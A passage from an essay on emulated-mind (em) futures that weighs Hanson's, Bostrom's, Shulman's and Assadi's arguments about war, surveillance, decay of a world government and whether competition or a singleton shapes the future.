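Hanson forecasts fewer small wars but more big ones because em cities would be large. With most ems in a few city-states, there would be fewer borders to fight over, but any war would involve a large part of the world. Poverty should make ems more willing to fight, though their greater subjective age should make them less so. Ems with distant backups needn't fear death in the ordinary sense, but they would fear losing the hardware they run on.

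If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, an em running at 1,000 times human speed would have nearly three weeks of subjective time to negotiate. That should make accidental wars that begin in haste less likely, but it would do little to prevent wars that begin because each side understands its position well.

Uneven growth could cause a war of that kind. Suppose two cities start at the same size, and each one's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined size. One doubles every three weeks and the other every four. After 12 weeks they have grown 16-fold and 8-fold, so the slower city's chance of winning has fallen from a half to a third. If the cities divide disputed resources in proportion to their chances of winning, the slower city can expect a third of the resources if it waits the 12 weeks, or half minus the cost of war if it attacks at the start. It attacks if war costs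 less than a sixth of the resources.

The faster city would prefer to promise an equal division, but nobody could hold it to the promise once it was stronger. Drawing on work by the political scientist James Fearon, Assadi calls this a commitment problem and considers it a major cause of war between states. Enforceable treaties would therefore reduce the risk of war while increasing the power of whoever enforced them.

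A city might also win by growth alone. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and that a similar acceleration might take a future power from 15% to 95%. If an em city began with 15% of world output and doubled every three weeks while the rest of the world doubled every four, it would reach half of world output in about 30 weeks and 95% in about 81 weeks.

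Competition would prevent this if other cities copied the leader's methods quickly. If they matched its growth rate after eight weeks, its share would stop rising at about 22%. Futarchy's public prices might speed up the copying. A lead based on skilled clans or a secret tweak to their minds would last longer.

Bostrom suggests that war could also lead to a single authority if the catastrophe persuaded survivors that they needed one, just as the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. He thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, partly because the largest political units have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organisations. Assadi acknowledges this trend but adds that no state has ever ruled the whole world.

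### Distance and surveillance

The speed that helps a ruler within a city would make it harder to rule the world. A signal takes a tenth of a second to reach a city 15,000 km away and return. That delay would feel like 100 seconds to a ruler running at 1,000 times human speed, and nearly 28 hours to one running at a million times. A fast ruler would have to govern distant cities through copies. A copy running at a million times human speed would live through more than a century in an hour, long enough to develop its own opinions. Resetting the copies would prevent this, but would also erase what they had learned about local politics.

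Distant cities would also have their own industries, laws and mixtures of clans. A rule that suits a city of programmers might ruin one that makes hardware. A government that allows for every difference has to make more exceptions and supervise more officials. Hanson counts such diversity among the main disadvantages of governing on a large scale.

Surveillance would also use a lot of resources. Shulman points out that a government could create one loyal copy to watch each of the other residents. If each watcher ran as fast as the em it watched, surveillance would take up half of all em hardware. A city that tried this on its own would probably fall far behind its rivals, but a government without rivals could sustain it.

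Random checks would take much less work than constant watching. If a watcher checks a random 5% of an em's hours, a plot that takes 100 hours has only a 0.6% chance of going unseen, but one that takes five hours has a 77% chance. These figures assume that the government knows where every em is. It could detect a large hidden population by its heat. But ten conspirators running at a million times human speed would use only as much hardware as 10,000 ems at 1,000 times, a tiny part of a city of billions, and could do years of work in a few minutes.

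This supports Hanson's view that worldwide surveillance would be hard to manage, at least against small, fast groups. His view is less convincing for rival cities, because an army's factories and power stations are much easier to see than ten ems. Ems would have better surveillance and lie detection, which Bostrom expects to make a singleton more likely, but they would also use cryptography more widely, which he expects to make some kinds of singleton less likely.

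### Decay without rivals

In *Will World Government Rot?* (2021), Hanson asks whether a global government would get worse with age. Large software systems do, because each change makes their parts more dependent on one another. Eventually, further changes become so difficult that engineers start again. Legal systems become tangled too. The Roman emperor Justinian had the law simplified, and Napoleon later adapted that code, but such repairs are rare. Older firms grow more slowly, and industries with very few firms innovate less. Empires rise and fall, and Hanson later added evidence from a 2023 study by Scheffer and colleagues, which found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged.

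Biospheres and competitive industries, by contrast, keep accumulating improvements while their individual members decay and die. Hanson asks which kind of system a world government would resemble, and whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to protect it, but he doesn't claim to know. The comparisons suggest that competition matters, but they don't show how fast a world government would decay.

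An em government might decay quickly in calendar time. Officials running at 1,000 times human speed could pile up a thousand years' worth of rules and exceptions in one year. They could bring back archived copies of the founders, who would remember what each rule was for. But the founders would have to deal with contracts and machines built around the later rules.

Futarchy may offer little protection here. Hanson wrote in *Futarchy Futurism* that it is better at stopping a few big mistakes than at preventing a slow decline caused by many small decisions. A market can reject one terrible trade law, but ten thousand minor exemptions could do as much damage even if each is too small to move the price.

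Decay also doesn't guarantee that a government will fall. Hanson's evidence includes a finding that a firm's chance of dying doesn't seem to depend on its age, even though older firms grow more slowly. An inefficient firm loses customers to competitors, and a weak empire may lose provinces to its neighbours. A world government has no neighbours, so it could become much worse at building cooling mains and still be strong enough to stop any city from leaving. Supporters of many powers therefore have to show that a single authority would lose its ability to suppress rivals as well as to govern well.

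### Competition or choice

Bostrom argues that some problems may have no solution as long as independent powers compete. Besides arms races, his examples are extreme inequality, in which a state or an individual gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else, and a race to settle space that uses up resources people could have put to better use. One of Hanson's own models predicts this kind of race without a single authority.

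Competition could also change ems themselves. Suppose a tweak raises output by 5% but sometimes alters an em's values or causes mental illness. If clans that refuse it cannot pay for their hardware, every surviving clan will use it, including those that hate the result. Shulman thinks ems might create a singleton to prevent this if they could coordinate in time. A singleton could forbid the tweak everywhere or subsidise the clans that refused it. A city that did either alone would mostly slow its own growth.

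Assadi calls the result of unchecked competition an "evolutionary future", in which the world develops in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. By this definition, such a future could be good or bad. Farming may be an example. Early farmers were less healthy and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win conflicts and farming spread.

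Assadi considers three things that might prevent such a future. A world government could ban harmful practices that give a competitive advantage. Independent powers could do so together if they coordinated strongly enough, as fishers in Alanya, Turkey, did in the 1970s when they agreed to rotate fishing spots and policed the agreement themselves. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that communities could safely ignore their competitors. Some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers couldn't reach them.

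If competition decides the future whenever all three are missing, then

$$P(E)\ \ge\ P(\bar G)\times P(\bar M\mid \bar G)\times P(\bar D\mid \bar G,\bar M)$$

where *E* is an evolutionary future, *G* a world government, *M* strong coordination among many powers, and *D* a strong advantage for defence, with a bar meaning that the thing doesn't exist. Somebody who puts the three probabilities on the right at 60%, 50% and 70% should give an evolutionary future at least a 21% chance. Assadi doesn't endorse any particular estimate. The formula gives a minimum because a world government could still fail to choose a direction, and it leaves out the possibility that everyone dies first.

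Hanson's main scenario is close to an evolutionary future, because he assumes strong competition and no singleton. Dense, hot cities also seem poorly suited to the defensive route, because an attacker who broke the cooling could stop billions of minds. That leaves treaties and a single authority. The advantage of treaties is that one bad ruler can't corrupt all their members at once.

A single authority could make choices that lead to worse results than competition would. Assadi quotes Bryan Caplan's argument that a worldwide totalitarian state might be unusually stable, because nobody could compare it with anything better and it could stagnate without falling behind rivals. Assadi suggests that coordination among many powers may be a more promising goal than world government, and leaves it to later work to assess how good or bad an evolutionary future would be.

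### Where size stops helping

Much of this disagreement is about the size at which governing more cities stops being worthwhile. When Hanson answered Shulman, he assumed that shared values would raise that size only a little. His warning about world futarchy requires a much larger change, like the fall in *k* from 1 to 1/6 in the model above. These positions are compatible, because better decisions could have a larger effect than making ems more alike. But trials of futarchy provide little evidence that it would have so large an effect, because nobody has used decision markets to run even a small city.

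The improvement would also have to last after the rivals were gone. In the model, when one government rules all 12 cities, each city is worse off than it would be alone once *k* rises above about 0.45. A world government could therefore begin as the best arrangement for everyone, worsen until every city would prefer independence, and keep them all by force.

Bostrom and Shulman need to assume only that one government can keep inspecting and disarming rivals across the whole world. It doesn't have to be good at allocating space, designing pipes or choosing taxes at that scale. Someone who expects many powers to persist has to believe either that inspecting and disarming rivals becomes too hard before one authority covers every city, or that decay would eventually make the authority unable to do it. Hanson's evidence about firms, software and legal codes mostly concerns growth and flexibility,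 which a government without rivals may be able to do without.
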